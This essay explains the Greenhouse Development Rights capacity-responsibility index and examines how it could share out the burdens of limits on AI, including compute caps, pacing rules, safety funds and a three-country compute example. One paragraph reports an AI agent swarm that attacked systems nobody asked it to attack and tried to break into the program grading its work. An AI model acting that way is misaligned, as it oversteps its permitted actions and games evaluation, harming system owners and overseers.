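# The Greenhouse Development Rights capacity-responsibility index applied to limits on AI

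## What is the Greenhouse Development Rights index, and which limits on AI could it share out?

The Greenhouse Development Rights (GDR) framework is a proposal for dividing the cost of protecting the climate among countries. Each country's share depends on how much it can afford and how much it has already emitted, and people who are still poor owe nothing. Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha (2007), in *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World*, reduced the proposal to one figure per country, the Responsibility and Capacity Index, which they then called an "Indicator". They did not have artificial intelligence in mind. But in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI laboratories asked for slower development, and a serious limit on AI would, like a limit on emissions, start a quarrel over who has to give up how much.

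### The climate problem

Baer and two colleagues wanted global emissions to peak in 2015 and then fall by 6 percent a year, reaching 80 percent below their 1990 level in 2050. They judged that this path offered a reasonable chance of keeping warming under 2°C. It also left a very small carbon budget, the total that the world could still emit, and a rich minority had already used most of the room for emissions. The three pointed out that even if every industrialized country stopped emitting overnight, poor countries would have to move off fossil fuels very quickly while still fighting poverty. Countries had usually escaped poverty by burning more fossil fuel, so a negotiator from a poor country could refuse to sign such a deal for fear that the country would stay poor for good.

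The Climate Equity Reference Project's *About the Greenhouse Development Rights project* quotes a principle from the 1992 United Nations climate convention. Under Article 3.1, governments should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every country has a duty, but it is heavier for those that did more of the damage or can do more about it. Article 3.4 adds a right to sustainable development. Neither article includes numbers, so they can't be used on their own to calculate each country's share.

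The index has three parts. The development threshold is the income below which a person has no obligation, set at $9,000 a year in purchasing power parity (PPP), a currency conversion that corrects for differences in price levels. A country's capacity is the sum of each person's income above that threshold. Its responsibility is its cumulative emissions since a start date, excluding those from consumption below the threshold.

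Together, these gave the United States, with 4.7 percent of the world's people, 34.3 percent of the global burden in 2007. The European Union's share was 26.6 percent, China's was 7.0 percent with a fifth of the world's people, and India's was 0.3 percent. The general method is older than the framework. The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework credits Kirk Smith, who published a version with two colleagues in 1993. It does not defend one set of shares as correct, and its later online calculator lets users choose their own settings and see what each country would then owe.

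### Compute, training and frontier models

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers. During training, a computer runs a model on example after example and adjusts the numbers each time to bring the output closer to what the developers want. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 32 years for a training run of 10^24 operations, while ten thousand such chips working together would need little more than a day.

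Besides training models, AI laboratories use a great deal of compute to run finished models for customers and to do experiments to find better methods. A frontier model is among the most capable at the time it is made, so the label soon applies to newer models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that four years earlier models could barely write a coherent line of code, and that they now write most of the code at major AI companies.

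Dario Amodei is an interested party because he is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting limits now. One is that AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Outside evidence of the speed-up comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which examined Anthropic's internal data over about eleven weeks. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year before, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

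Amodei's other reason is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies might be able to take over the entire internet, though this is one person's forecast.

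*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the practical reason for limiting compute, even though the worry is about what models do. Frontier research and training need large amounts of compute, and the chips come from one very specific supply chain. Inspectors can find a building full of chips but not an idea for a better algorithm. How closely compute tracks capability is contested. The essay also warns that attempts at restraint can do more harm than good.

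### A cap on compute

The simplest limit is a ceiling on compute. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, drafted one with Akash Wasil as a treaty, borrowing from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. States would ban any AI system above 10^24 FLOP, whether civilian or military. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show they followed safety rules, such as outside audits and risk estimates. The lower threshold is so low that the single chip described above would cross it in twelve days. Because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute, Miotti expected that both thresholds would have to come down over time, and the draft requires the parties to meet at least once a year to review them. A new international agency could lift the ban given compelling evidence that people could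 build human-level and superhuman AI safely.

This kind of cap leaves an index nothing to divide. A laboratory in California and one in Nairobi both stop at 10^24, and no country's limit depends on what another country does. The burden of stopping would differ enormously between the two, but the draft has no mechanism for evening it out. The closest provision is Article VII, a single sentence in which states promise to work in good faith towards spreading the benefits of safe AI around the world.

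Later proposals limit the stock of equipment rather than the size of a single model. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let its parties own or operate AI chips that could lead to superhuman AI if left unsupervised, and deny those chips to everyone else. A poor country that stayed out would lose access altogether, so the terms of entry matter a great deal. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a cruder limit, an agreement with China on how many gigawatts of new data centres anyone may build.

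A limit on total gigawatts differs from Miotti's ceiling and is much closer to a carbon budget. Suppose the world agreed on 50 new gigawatts (an invented figure). It would then have to decide how many go to the United States, how many to China, and whether India or Brazil gets any. The index could help with that decision, though indirectly. According to the Climate Equity Reference Project, the framework divides effort, not the atmosphere itself, because the atmosphere has no room left to hand out. Applied to data centres, it would share out the reduction, so each country would start from what it would have built without an agreement and subtract its share of the global cut.

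### A slower pace

Most of the recent argument has concerned the speed of AI development. Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday, 12 September 2026, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the replies. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs a rival laboratory, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed pacing. By evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had said that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Anthropic had earlier floated a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on missile treaties, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that it offered few specifics. The same-day agreement among the four biggest competitors was new in September.

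Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders confirm that they did. The plan has three steps. First, each company gives evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. Second, companies in democracies agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The third step is to try to bring in authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. Amodei limits how much the democracies can slow down, because if they slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

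ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three forms the global step could take, from easiest to hardest. States might ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They might agree to test models before release. Or they might set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei compares to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. The comparison suits an index fairly well, because those negotiators had to settle how many missiles each side could keep.

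Agreement in principle did not settle what "slow" would mean. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, list some candidates: capability thresholds, compute allocation, or how a company splits its resources between serving current models and developing new ones. They also report that Beijing rejected the idea and that President Trump showed no interest in it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how a company allocates its compute, what share of AI research AI performs, and how well humans oversee AI agents.

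At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026) describes its provisions in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry. One would block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. Another would impose a waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Like the GDR framework, they would exempt the small, but the exemption would depend on how capable a company's models are rather than on poverty.

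The delays so far are short. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and the race. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this is a lot, given that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström, who had compared the race to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h, reckoned in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the offer amounted to slowing down to 85.

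In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had objected in September to the source of the proposal. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and Karpf saw no reason to let the industry police itself. This objection matters more for burden-sharing than Häggström's does, because if the leading companies choose the unit for measuring the slowdown, they partly choose who bears the burden.

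A 14-day waiting period, like Miotti's ceiling, is the same for everybody, but the losses it causes differ. A company that leads by two months gives up part of its lead, while a country with no frontier laboratory loses nothing directly but may have to wait longer for a useful medicine or a better crop model. An index cannot divide these losses until somebody converts them to a common unit. Dividing them would be easier if compute allocation became the standard for pacing, since compute is at least a quantity.

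### A fund for safety and verification

Money is the easiest thing for the index to share out, and a safer slowdown would need a fair amount of it. Singer argues for investment in tools for verification, by which a company or state proves that it is keeping its word, and calls the science behind them "nascent". Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development. Present funding arrangements are thin. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although the companies it evaluates give it access to their models. Miotti's draft would create an international agency to check compliance and do its own research, but the article establishing it has no rule on who pays.

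The index needs the least alteration when it is used to share out the cost of an AI safety fund. In 2007 Baer and colleagues imagined a climate programme costing 1 percent of gross world product, and calculated that people above the development threshold would pay an average of $780 a year in the United States, $142 in China and $51 in India. An AI safety fund could divide its costs in the same way once somebody had decided how large it should be, but the fund alone would not slow anyone's AI development.

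Nobody appears to have published a Responsibility and Capacity Index for AI, for a fund or for any other kind of limit. Building one would be difficult even with complete data, because AI differs from carbon emissions. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, a tonne of it does the same harm wherever it is emitted, and nearly everyone emits some just to get by. Frontier models come from a handful of companies in two or three countries, and most training runs have so far harmed no one. These differences raise the question of which parts of the index can be applied to AI.

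## How does the index turn incomes and emissions into national shares?

Baer and colleagues calculated a country's share in 2007 from its population, average income, Gini coefficient and carbon dioxide emissions per person from 1990 to 2005. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same income to 1 if one person has all of it. In 2005 China had 1.31 billion people, an average income of $6,920 a year, a Gini coefficient of 0.449 and emissions per person since 1990 of 10.7 tonnes of carbon. The United States had 301 million people, an average income of $41,565, a Gini coefficient of 0.464 and emissions per person of 80.4 tonnes.

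The data cover 158 countries and vary in quality. "Income" here means gross domestic product per person at purchasing power parity, so it includes money that no household receives, such as profits that companies keep. Emissions include those from burning fossil fuels but not those from deforestation. The main database lacked a Gini coefficient for about 30 countries, and where no other source had one, the figure is a guess based on similar countries.

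### Capacity

How much of a country's income lies above the $9,000 threshold depends on how that income is distributed, not just on the average. Baer and colleagues imagine two countries, each with a million people and an average income of $5,000. In Fairland everyone earns exactly $5,000, so nobody reaches the threshold and the country owes nothing. In Unfairland 98 percent of people earn $3,000 and the other 2 percent earn $103,000. Each of these 20,000 people has $94,000 above the threshold, which gives Unfairland a capacity of $1.88 billion, more than a third of its national income.

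Baer, Fieldman and colleagues (2008), in *Greenhouse Development Rights*, calculate a country's obligation as if it were the sum of the obligations of the people who live there. A simpler rule would compare each country's average income with the threshold, but it would exempt both countries. It would also have exempted China in 2005, including every rich person in Shanghai.

There is no record of what every person in the world earns, so the 2007 calculation estimates the distribution of income in each country with a log-normal curve. This means that the logarithms of people's incomes form a symmetrical bell curve, while the incomes themselves cluster somewhat below the average, with a few far above it. The main practical advantage of a log-normal curve is that it can be drawn from just the average income and the Gini coefficient.

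Call the population P, the average income m, the threshold T and the Gini coefficient G. N(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and N⁻¹ does the reverse, turning a share back into a position on the curve. The first step converts the Gini coefficient into the spread of the bell, σ:

σ = √2 × N⁻¹((1 + G) / 2)

The second finds where the threshold falls on the bell, in standard deviations from the centre:

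z = [ln(T / m) + σ² / 2] / σ

The share of people above the threshold is then 1 − N(z), and the country's capacity, C, is:

C = P × [m × N(σ − z) − T × (1 − N(z))]

The first term in the brackets is the total income of people above the threshold, divided by the whole population. The second subtracts the first $9,000 each of them earns, because the threshold works like the tax-free allowance in an income tax. A person who earns $15,000 therefore adds $6,000 to the country's capacity.

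China's Gini coefficient was 0.449, and (1 + 0.449) / 2 is 0.7245. The point with that share of a bell curve below it is 0.596 standard deviations above the centre. Multiplying 0.596 by √2 gives σ = 0.843, the standard deviation of the logarithm of income. The threshold is 1.30 times the average income, and the natural logarithm of 1.30 is 0.263. Adding σ²/2, which is 0.356, and dividing the sum by σ gives z = 0.733. About 76.8 percent of a bell curve lies below that point, so 23.2 percent of Chinese people had incomes above the threshold.

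The richest 23 percent received N(σ − z) = N(0.110) = 0.544, or 54 percent, of China's income, which equals $3,763 for every person in the country. The first $9,000 of each of their incomes is exempt, which comes to $2,085 per person in the country. The remaining $1,678 counts as capacity and is 24.2 percent of the average income. Baer and colleagues report 23.2 percent for the share of people and 24.3 percent for the share of income counted as capacity, so the formulas reproduce their results to within rounding. China's capacity was about $2.2 trillion out of a national income of $9.1 trillion.

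By the same steps, 90.5 percent of Americans are above the threshold and 79 percent of American income counts as capacity. This is why the United States had 31.8 percent of the world's capacity with 20.2 percent of its income, while China had 7.1 percent of the capacity with 14.7 percent of the income.

Inequality makes a large difference to the capacity of real countries too. Romania and Brazil had similar average incomes in 2005, $9,064 and $8,587, but Brazil was more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.566 against Romania's 0.352. A larger share of Romanians were above the threshold, 38 percent against 28 percent of Brazilians. But the Brazilians above the threshold were much further above it, so 41 percent of Brazil's income counted as capacity, against 26 percent of Romania's.

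The log-normal curve is less accurate at its two ends, as Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues acknowledged a year later in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, the second edition of the proposal. This hardly matters for the United States, where nearly everyone is above the threshold, but it matters more for India, where only 3.8 percent of people were above it in the 2007 figures, so all of the country's capacity comes from the upper end of the curve.

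### Responsibility

Responsibility is calculated the same way, with emissions in place of income. This requires knowing how much people at each income level emit. A few researchers had estimated those emissions for single countries, but no one had done so for 158. Baer and colleagues therefore assumed that emissions within a country are proportional to income, so someone who earns twice as much emits twice as much. They called this assumption "oversimple" but reasonable for their purposes.

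If E is a country's average emissions per person since 1990, a person with income y has emitted E × y / m. Someone exactly at the threshold has emitted E × T / m, and the calculation exempts that amount for everybody. What counts is the difference, (E / m) × (y − T). Because E / m is the same for everyone in the country, adding up over all the people above the threshold gives:

R = C × (E / m)

A country's responsibility is its capacity multiplied by its cumulative emissions per unit of income. In China, 24 percent of income is above the threshold and counts as capacity, so 24 percent of cumulative emissions count as responsibility, or 2.6 of the 10.7 tonnes per person. In the United States, the share is 79 percent for both income and emissions, so 63.5 of the 80.4 tonnes per person count.

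Responsibility therefore depends heavily on capacity, and the only new fact it adds about each country is its emissions per dollar. If every country had emitted the same amount per dollar, each would have the same share of responsibility as of capacity, and the choice of weights would make no difference. A country with almost no capacity also has almost no responsibility, however much it has emitted. Uzbekistan had emitted 18.7 tonnes per person since 1990, well above China's figure, but only 4 percent of its income was above the threshold, so the index counts less than one tonne of that per person.

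The income threshold is the same everywhere, but the amount of emissions exempted varies by country. A person with an income of $9,000 has an exemption of about 14 tonnes of carbon in China, 17 in the United States and 43 in Russia, where each dollar of income came with far more carbon. Baer and colleagues call the exempt emissions "survival emissions", but it is hard to see why survival should take three times as much carbon in Russia as in China. One possible defence is that people in Russia can't choose how the country generates its power.

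The calculation also uses incomes from 2005 to decide how much of the emissions since 1990 to count. China's economy grew very fast over those fifteen years, so many of the people above the threshold in 2005 had been below it when China emitted much of the carbon. The formula still counts 24 percent of China's emissions for the whole period. If richer people emit less per dollar than poorer people, that share is too high, because the formula assumes that every dollar of income produces the same emissions.

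Assuming that people's carbon emissions are proportional to their incomes is a fair first guess, since richer people tend to use more energy. A similar assumption about compute would be much harder to justify for frontier AI, because a laboratory's compute has little to do with how income is spread across the population.

### One number from two

To combine the two measures, Baer and colleagues multiplied them, with exponents as weights:

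RCI = R^0.4 × C^0.6

RCI stands for Responsibility and Capacity Indicator, the index's original name. Capacity has the larger exponent because the index's three designers thought it less fair to give a poor country a larger share of the burden for its high emissions than to give a rich country a larger share despite its low emissions. They accepted that other weights were defensible. The exponents add up to 1, so if a country's responsibility and capacity both rise by 10 percent, its index also rises by 10 percent. A country's share of the burden is its index divided by the total for all countries.

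Substituting the formula for responsibility makes it easier to see what the index does:

RCI = C × (E / m)^0.4

The United States had about 4.5 times China's capacity. It had also emitted 25 percent more carbon per dollar of 2005 income, 1.93 kilograms against China's 1.55. Raising that ratio of 1.25 to the power 0.4 reduces the difference to 9 percent. The American index is therefore about 4.9 times the Chinese one, and nearly all of the gap comes from capacity. The published shares, 34.3 and 7.0 percent, have the same ratio.

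The table gives the 2007 results, each as a percentage of the world total.

| | Population | Income | Emissions 1990–2005 | Capacity | Responsibility | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.7 | 20.2 | 23.7 | 31.8 | 37.0 | 34.3 |
| European Union | 7.7 | 21.5 | 17.8 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 26.6 |
| China | 20.4 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Russia | 2.2 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
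| South Africa | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Brazil | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| India | 17.0 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

China had produced 13.8 percent of the emissions but has only 6.6 percent of the responsibility, mostly because of the threshold. India's fall is proportionally larger, from 3.8 percent to 0.3 percent. If a climate programme had cost 1 percent of gross world product, or $617 billion, the United States would have owed $212 billion a year under the index, China $43 billion and India about $2 billion.

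The appendix also calculates the index for individuals. In a country where someone on $9,000 has emitted 9 tonnes, a person on $15,000 is $6,000 and 6 tonnes above the threshold and has an index of 379. A person on $20,000 is $11,000 and 11 tonnes above it and has an index of 694. The second index is 11/6 of the first, the same ratio as their incomes above the threshold. Within a country, then, every dollar above $9,000 adds the same amount to a person's index, however high their income.

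### How much the settings matter

Baer and colleagues tested their choices by recalculating the shares with the threshold set a third lower and then a third higher, and also with different weights. The middle column of the table below shows their reference case.

| Share of index (%) | Threshold $6,000 | Threshold $12,000 | Reference case | Capacity weight 0.8 | Capacity weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
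| United States | 31.1 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 33.1 | 35.4 |
| European Union | 25.7 | 26.8 | 26.6 | 27.8 | 25.4 |
| China | 9.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Russia | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| South Africa | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| India | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

China's share changes by 3.4 percentage points when the threshold changes and by 0.2 when the weights change. The threshold has this effect because the capacity formula counts only income above it. About 38 percent of China's income counts with a threshold of $6,000, but only 16 percent counts with $12,000. The US figure falls only from 86 to 73 percent, because most American income is far above either threshold. Raising the threshold therefore moves some of the burden from China to the United States. The lower threshold adds only about $3 billion to India's annual bill, but that is an increase of roughly 150 percent.

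Changing the weights on capacity and responsibility has little effect on China's share because its emissions per dollar were close to the average for the countries that carry most of the burden. Even if the index used only capacity or only responsibility, China's share would stay between 6.6 and 7.1 percent. The United States' share would range from 31.8 to 37.0 percent.

The three concluded that the weights generally matter substantially less than the threshold, and named Russia as the notable exception. Russia had emitted 4.8 kilograms of carbon per dollar, two and a half times the American figure, so it does much better when capacity has more weight. But Russia isn't quite an exception in their own numbers, because over the ranges they tested, the threshold changes its share by 1.4 points and the weights change it by 1.0. The European Union and South Africa are better examples. The weights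 change the European Union's share by 2.4 points, and the threshold changes it by 1.1. The three explained that the weights matter only to countries with much more capacity than responsibility, or the reverse, and that does hold in general.

Negotiators from different countries would therefore dispute different parts of the index. China and India would care most about where the threshold is set. The European Union, which is rich and had relatively low emissions per dollar, would gain from a greater weight on responsibility.

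### The second edition

The second edition appeared in November 2008, with Eric Kemp-Benedict as a fourth author. It lowered the threshold to $7,500, or about $20 a day, to match research on the income at which people in China and India begin to have some money to spare. It also replaced multiplication with a weighted sum:

RCI = a × R + b × C

Here R and C are a country's percentages of world responsibility and capacity, and the weights a and b add up to 1. Baer and colleagues set both weights to 0.5, which makes the index a plain average. For 2010, the United States had 29.7 percent of capacity and 36.4 percent of responsibility, so its share of the burden was 33.1 percent. China had 5.8 percent of capacity and 5.2 percent of responsibility, so its share was 5.5 percent.

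The new formula changed little for most countries, and the four authors adopted it partly for simplicity and partly because it gave better results for unusual ones. Under the old formula, which multiplied capacity and responsibility, a rich country with no responsibility would have an index of zero and pay nothing. Under the new one, which adds them, its index would be half its capacity share. Every rich country has some responsibility for carbon emissions, but many have never trained a frontier AI model, so the choice of formula could matter a great deal for AI.

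China's share fell from 7.0 percent in the first edition to 5.5 percent in the second, even though the second used a lower threshold, which should have raised it. The main reason appears to be new price data. Just after the first edition came out, the World Bank revised its purchasing power figures and found that earlier ones had considerably overestimated the economies of developing countries. The first edition had put China's average income at $6,920 in 2005, while the second projected $5,899 for 2010, after five more years of very fast growth. The statistical correction thus changed China's share by more than the choice of weights could.

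The second edition's most important change was to let the shares vary over time. It recalculated the index for each year from the International Energy Agency's projections of growth and emissions, instead of using one year's data.

| Share of index (%) | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33.1 | 29.1 | 25.5 |
| European Union | 25.7 | 22.9 | 19.6 |
| China | 5.5 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
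| Russia | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| India | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

China's share nearly triples in twenty years, to 15.2 percent in 2030 (the preface gives 15.3), and India's more than quadruples from a very low start. In a country near the threshold, growth raises both total income and the fraction of it that counts. About 30 percent of China's income was above the threshold in 2010, and the projection for 2020 was 44 percent. In a country as rich as the United States, most income already counts, so growth can't raise that fraction much further, and the country's share falls as others catch up.

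These are projections from 2008, and the actual figures for 2020 may have differed. The mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures, though. A country can sign an agreement with a small share of the total obligation and, with no change in the rules, have three times that share two decades later.

### The calculator

The second edition came with an online calculator in which anyone could change the threshold and the weights. According to the project's website, Greenhouse Development Rights (2009), more settings would be added, including the date from which emissions are counted and the target path for global emissions. The tool grew into the Climate Equity Reference Calculator, and the framework took on the broader name of the Climate Equity Reference Project. Kemp-Benedict, Athanasiou and colleagues (2018) documented how the calculator works in *Calculations for the Climate Equity Reference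 Calculator (CERc)*.

In the later calculator, users choose the weights, the start date and the level of progressivity, which is how much more heavily the index counts high incomes than moderate ones. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), where two of the framework's authors worked, describes these settings in *The Climate Equity Reference Calculator*. The aim, according to Greenhouse Development Rights' *About the Climate Equity Reference Project*, is to support a wide range of plausible readings of the climate convention's principles.

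The original index counts each dollar of income above $7,500 equally, but it can be made progressive. The second edition's figures for 2020 assume a global programme costing 1 percent of gross world product. An American earning $15,000 would pay $131 a year, one earning $30,000 would pay $395, and one earning $120,000 would pay $1,974. Each pays about 1.75 percent of income above $7,500. Baer and colleagues called this a "flat tax" and a conservative assumption, and thought many people would find it fairer to count the millionth dollar more than the ten-thousandth. That would shift more of the burden to rich people, and so to rich countries.

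The full calculator also lets users choose between two ways of counting emissions, according to SEI's *The Climate Equity Reference Calculator and Pledge Scorecard*. Production-based accounting assigns a country everything emitted on its territory, while consumption-based accounting assigns the emissions from making a product to the country that buys it. The choice matters a lot for exporters. The second edition cites an estimate by Peters and Hertwich that China's net exports of carbon in 2005 equalled 17.8 percent of its domestic emissions, more than France emitted at home. Switching to consumption-based accounting would lower the emissions counted for developing countries as a whole by 8.1 percent and raise those counted for industrialized countries by 5.6 percent.

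Organizations choose settings that fit their view of fairness and publish the result. Friends of the Earth and the Jubilee South campaign on debt built a map of national fair shares from one set of settings, which Greenhouse Development Rights' *Climatefairshares.org* (2014) labels "high equity". It counts emissions from 1850, weights responsibility and capacity equally, and adds a "luxury threshold" of $50,000 to make the index more progressive. Someone with a different view could start the count in 1990 and leave out the luxury threshold, and the same calculator would give the United States a smaller share.

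Other tools have since borrowed individual parts of the index. One, fair-shares, uses the development threshold as an "income floor", though its *Parameter Effects Reference* warns that the original framework was for sharing burdens. In an example there, the United States receives 0.5 percent of the tool's allocation if only past emissions count and 3.4 percent if only capability counts, while India receives 8.2 and 16.9 percent respectively. Weights that hardly affected China and India in 2007 can therefore matter a great deal in a different formula based on the same ideas.

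## What burden would be divided if AI were limited?

An index share is a percentage, so a country can't tell what it owes until there is a total to divide. In climate policy, the total is a quantity of carbon. In a 2008 memo, Baer and colleagues estimated that in 2020 the world would have to emit about 3,700 million tonnes less carbon than it otherwise would. The European Union's index share was about 23 percent, so its part of the cut came to roughly 850 million tonnes. It would also owe the same share of the cost of adapting to the warming that happened anyway.

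A limit on AI has no agreed equivalent of those 3,700 million tonnes. It would impose several kinds of burden, and the index can divide only some of them.

### From a share to an allocation

The climate calculation starts from each country's baseline, which is what it would emit if there were no agreement. The sum of all the baselines, minus the emissions on the safe path, is the required cut. Each country takes its index share of the cut and subtracts that from its own baseline. What remains is its allocation, the amount it may still emit:

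allocation = baseline − (index share × required cut)

Baer and colleagues put the required cut for 2011 to 2025 at 31 billion tonnes of carbon. The United States would be responsible for about 11 billion of this and China for 2.1 billion.

The index divides a cost rather than giving people equal rights to emit, so a country that was going to emit a great deal can keep a large allocation if its index share is small. A rival approach called contraction and convergence would give people equal rights by shrinking the world's emissions while moving every country towards the same amount per person. Baer and two colleagues objected that equal portions of such a small carbon budget would still stifle poor countries.

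An allocation can also fall below zero, as the United Kingdom's does around 2021 in the 2007 figures. Its share of the cut up to 2025 was 1,368 million tonnes. If it reduced its own emissions as fast as the whole world had to, it would cut only 424 million tonnes at home and have to pay for the other 945 million abroad. China could sell it some of those reductions, because China could physically cut far more than its index share required. Baer and colleagues intended this result, since it makes rich countries pay for clean growth in poorer ones.

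The Greenhouse Development Rights proposal includes two safeguards. The baseline leaves out "no regrets" reductions, those that cost nothing or save money, so that a country gets no credit for insulating buildings when the insulation pays for itself. The proposal also suggests requiring rich countries to cut their own emissions by at least 6 percent a year, because they might otherwise buy all their cuts abroad and change nothing at home.

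### What a limit on AI would cost

Carbon suits this formula because emissions from different countries add up to a world total, avoiding a tonne has a price, and one country can pay for another's reduction. The costs of limiting AI are less uniform.

Funding for verification and safety research meets all three conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a budget for an international inspection body. The members of its Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would pay the regular budget and negotiate the split between themselves. The index would set the shares by formula instead, and would require Germany and Japan to pay as well.

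A second burden is forgone training runs. Compute, like carbon, can be totaled across countries, but most draft agreements set no world total. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 comparison of eight proposed agreements, found numerical thresholds in four of them. All are ceilings on training compute or processing speed, and the strict limit for a single run ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

The cost of cancelled training runs is harder to estimate than their number. A company that cancels a run keeps the money it would have spent on it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of a frontier computing cluster at around ten times that of a training run on it, so most of the investment is in equipment that has other uses. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest switching the equipment to those uses. In their example, a company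 cuts the share of its compute that goes to research on more capable models from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. The company's loss is what the abandoned research would have earned, minus what the extra customers pay. Outsiders can't observe what the research would have earned, and the company can only guess.

Some proposed limits use a unit that can't be added across laboratories. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a suggestion from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Two laboratories can both agree to stop at a certain loss, but the sum of their losses is meaningless, so there is no world total to divide.

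Limiting AI would also delay its benefits. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI improving itself, by about a year. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper about taxing the use of AI, cite estimates of AI's effect on world GDP that range from 1 to 45 percent, and any price put on a year's delay would be about as uncertain. The delay also can't be shifted from one country to another. If a cancer drug comes a year late, patients in Kenya and Canada both wait, even if Canada sends Kenya money. Some of the delay may not be a loss. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose research group wants a temporary pause by the United States and China, told Semafor that anyone hoping to benefit from AI-driven growth needs "to avoid the risks involved."

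The last part of the burden is loss of rank. Scher and colleagues list giving up America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposed treaty. They guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Rank can't be summed across countries, because when one country drops from first place to second, another moves up. Money may not compensate for this loss either. A government that fears a rival with better AI would want to spend the compensation on catching up, which the limit forbids. The same problem arises for a country that is behind, as in China's objection to permanent second place.

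Scher and colleagues recount that the Washington Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. The treaty also set their rank directly, allowing Britain and the United States equal tonnage in capital ships and Japan three fifths as much. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and it is not obvious that any payment formula would have kept it in.

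That leaves money and compute as the burdens the index can handle. Money is simple. With compute, the formula gives some odd results.

### Three countries and a cap

This example uses invented figures for a world of three countries. Without an agreement, Country A, the leading computing power, would use 70 units of compute. Country B, the second, would use 20, and Country C, which is rich but has few data centres, would use 10. They agree to cap the total at 60 units, which requires a cut of 40. Their index shares are 45, 15 and 40 percent respectively.

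| | Baseline | Index share | Part of the cut | Allocation | Cut as share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 45% | 18 | 52 | 26% |
| B | 20 | 15% | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| C | 10 | 40% | 16 | −6 | 160% |
| World | 100 | 100% | 40 | 60 | 40% |

If all three countries made the same percentage cut, each would lose 40 percent of its compute. Under the index, the country with by far the most compute loses 26 percent, while C has to switch off all of its compute and pay someone else to switch off six more units.

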